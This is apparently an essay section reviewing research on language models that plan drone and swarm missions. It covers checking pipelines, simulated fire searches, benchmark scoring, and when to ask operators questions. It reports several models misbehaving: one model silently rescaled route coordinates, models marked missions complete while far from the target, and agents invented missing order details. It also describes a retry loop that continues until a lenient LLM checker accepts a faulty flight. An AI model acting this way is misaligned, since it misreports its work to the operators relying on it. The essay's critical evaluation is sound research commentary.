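### Checking the program and then the flight

A program that looks right can still fly a drone into a building. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) therefore checks each program in two stages. The first checks that the program is valid code, calls only commands that exist and covers every part of the request. The second runs the program in a simulator and examines the flight. If either stage finds a fault, the software describes it to the model, which writes a new program. After 15 attempts without an acceptable program, the software hands the mission to a person.

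With these checks, 44 of 50 runs ended with an accepted program, compared with 17 of 50 when AeroGen had a single attempt. In a separate comparison that allowed up to three revisions, checking only the code produced 44% success, checking only the flight 56%, and checking both 88%. The code check alone let through delivery programs that hit a building in eight of ten runs and farm surveys that started from the wrong edge in all ten.

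AeroGen's single-attempt success rate in the later tests was 42% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34% with o3-mini, a cheaper model, down from 92% and 64% in the earlier tests. The later tests had ten runs per mission instead of five, changed an obstacle between runs and judged success differently, any of which might explain part of the gap. A perfect score on 25 attempts is weak evidence of how a system will do on a test set by somebody else.

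The AeroEval study counted a run as successful if the system's own checkers accepted the program. The flight checker for these missions is a language model, by default the same one that wrote the program. When Astu and colleagues compared it with experts, it accepted three of the 12 flights that the experts rejected.

That error rate matters more when the software keeps trying until the checker accepts something. Suppose each faulty flight has a 25% chance of acceptance, independently of the others. After four faulty flights in a row, the chance that the checker has accepted at least one is

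1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%.

After 15, it is about 99%. With only 12 rejected flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, and errors may repeat rather than occur independently. Still, some of the 44 accepted programs may well be wrong. The risk is highest for difficult missions because they take more attempts. Inspecting the radio towers took an average of 12.8.

This kind of checking is also too slow for most changes in flight. The time to an accepted program ranged from about two minutes for the search to 2.4 hours for the towers.

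### Finding a fire from one sentence

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real reconnaissance task, because the user doesn't say where to look. One example request is "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A language model on the ground uses an old aerial map to choose up to 15 places to inspect. Ordinary software divides them among the drones so that the longest route is as short as possible. A small vision model then scores a picture every 16 metres along each route, and the system reports the pictures most likely to show the incident.

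The researchers did not let the language model calculate routes because, in a prototype where it wrote the code for calculating them, one model rescaled the coordinates without any notice, which shifted every route.

The system located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 95.7%. In five of the 11 failures, the language model chose no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over it but the vision model didn't report it.

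A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident. This measure is generous because it ignores false alarms. A drone that reported every picture it took would have succeeded in 250 of the 255 missions, more than the real system did, but would have been nearly useless to the operator. The real system typically reported 37 pictures per mission. In the house-fire missions, about two-thirds of the reported pictures showed the fire, so an operator would have had to discard about a dozen others. Every mission contained an incident, so the study didn't test how many alarms the system would raise over a village without one.

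The measure also had no deadline. Sautenkov and colleagues did find a simple formula for flight time with N drones, which a commander could compare with a deadline before launch:

flight time ≈ 332 + 174/N seconds.

Most of the 332 seconds is the flight to the area and back, which every drone has to make. Adding a second drone saves about 87 seconds, while adding a fifth saves about 9. The formula fits these maps and one cruising speed, with no wind. The researchers ran each configuration only once, although *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out that identical inputs can produce different swarm behaviour.

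### What the tests left out

| System | What counted as success | What the researchers varied | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic harness | Flight records that met each mission's conditions | Models, autopilots and missions | Ambiguous orders and changes of plan in flight |
| AeroGen | An expected path or a list of conditions | Models, prompts and missions | Replanning and failed communications |
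| AeroEval | Acceptance by its own checkers | Models, missions and one obstacle | New orders in flight |
| UAV-SwarmAgent | One reported picture of the incident | Models, maps, incidents and number of drones | Wind, batteries, obstacles and new orders |

None of the four studies reports changing the weather or the commander's priorities during a flight. The only deliberate break in communications was in the harness study, and no language model was in control at the time. UAV-SwarmAgent's maps covered villages, forest and coast, but its simulated drones had no hills to avoid.

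No experienced commanders judged whether the plans served their intent. The closest equivalent was in the AeroEval study, where experts judged 15 simulated flights. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) recruited ten drone operators, three of them experts, but they carried out the missions and rated their own workload instead of judging the plans.

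Models appear less capable in broader tests of what they can do by themselves. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on single instructions such as "Take a closer look at the burning ship". Each model saw only the drone's camera pictures and had to choose every movement. The best model completed 34.8% of the missions. People using the same interface completed 70%, and people using a keyboard completed 84.4%, although only five people took part. Some models marked a mission complete after a few steps, while the drone was still far from the target.

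These models are several releases old, so the gap may have narrowed. The test also counted an inspection as successful only if the drone finished within 5 metres and 15 degrees of where a human operator had finished. A drone with an equally clear view from the other side of the ship would have failed, even if that view served the purpose of the inspection.

*MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could direct between 3 and 30 drones that could detect only what was nearby. The 1,500 tasks had 9,396 checks that the models couldn't see. The best system passed 70.3% of the tasks but, on average, met about 85% of each task's conditions. It often did most of a job and missed one requirement. A commander would need to know which requirement it missed, because a drone that films the road and spots the convoy has still failed if it doesn't warn the battalion.

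### Asking what the order means

Language models often don't ask for clarification when an order is unclear. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews research in which general-purpose agents tended to invent missing details of a command instead of asking for them. Another study in the review found that ten models asked too few questions, and that the problem worsened as conversations went on.

*Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a drone's software to choose which questions to ask its operator. When the drone meets something it can't identify, such as smoke that may or may not be safe to cross, the software plans a route for each possibility. If the routes are nearly the same, it continues without asking. If they differ, it asks the operator a yes-or-no question and drops the plans that the answer rules out. This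 applies the rule that a question is worth asking only when the answer could improve the plan.

In a simulated warehouse fire, a drone that never asked questions succeeded in 77% of missions. With the proposed method it succeeded in all of them and asked an average of 1.4 questions, compared with 2.0 for a drone that asked about everything. The researchers also ran 20 trials with a real drone, which had to collect medicine from "the box" in a room with several boxes. Success rose from 35% without questions to 100% with them. In both settings the operator could supply the missing fact, which won't always be possible.

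Fang and colleagues tested questions about obstacles and targets, but the same method could work for a commander's priorities. In the mountain pass, the software could make one plan for a commander who cares only about spotting the convoy and another for a commander who gives exposure a weight of 2. In clear air, the first plan uses the ridge and the second uses the valley, so the drone should ask whether staying unseen matters more than the better view. In fog, both plans use the valley, so the drone doesn't need to ask. The software would first have to identify exposure as something that might matter to the commander, and a language model's general knowledge could help it list such priorities.
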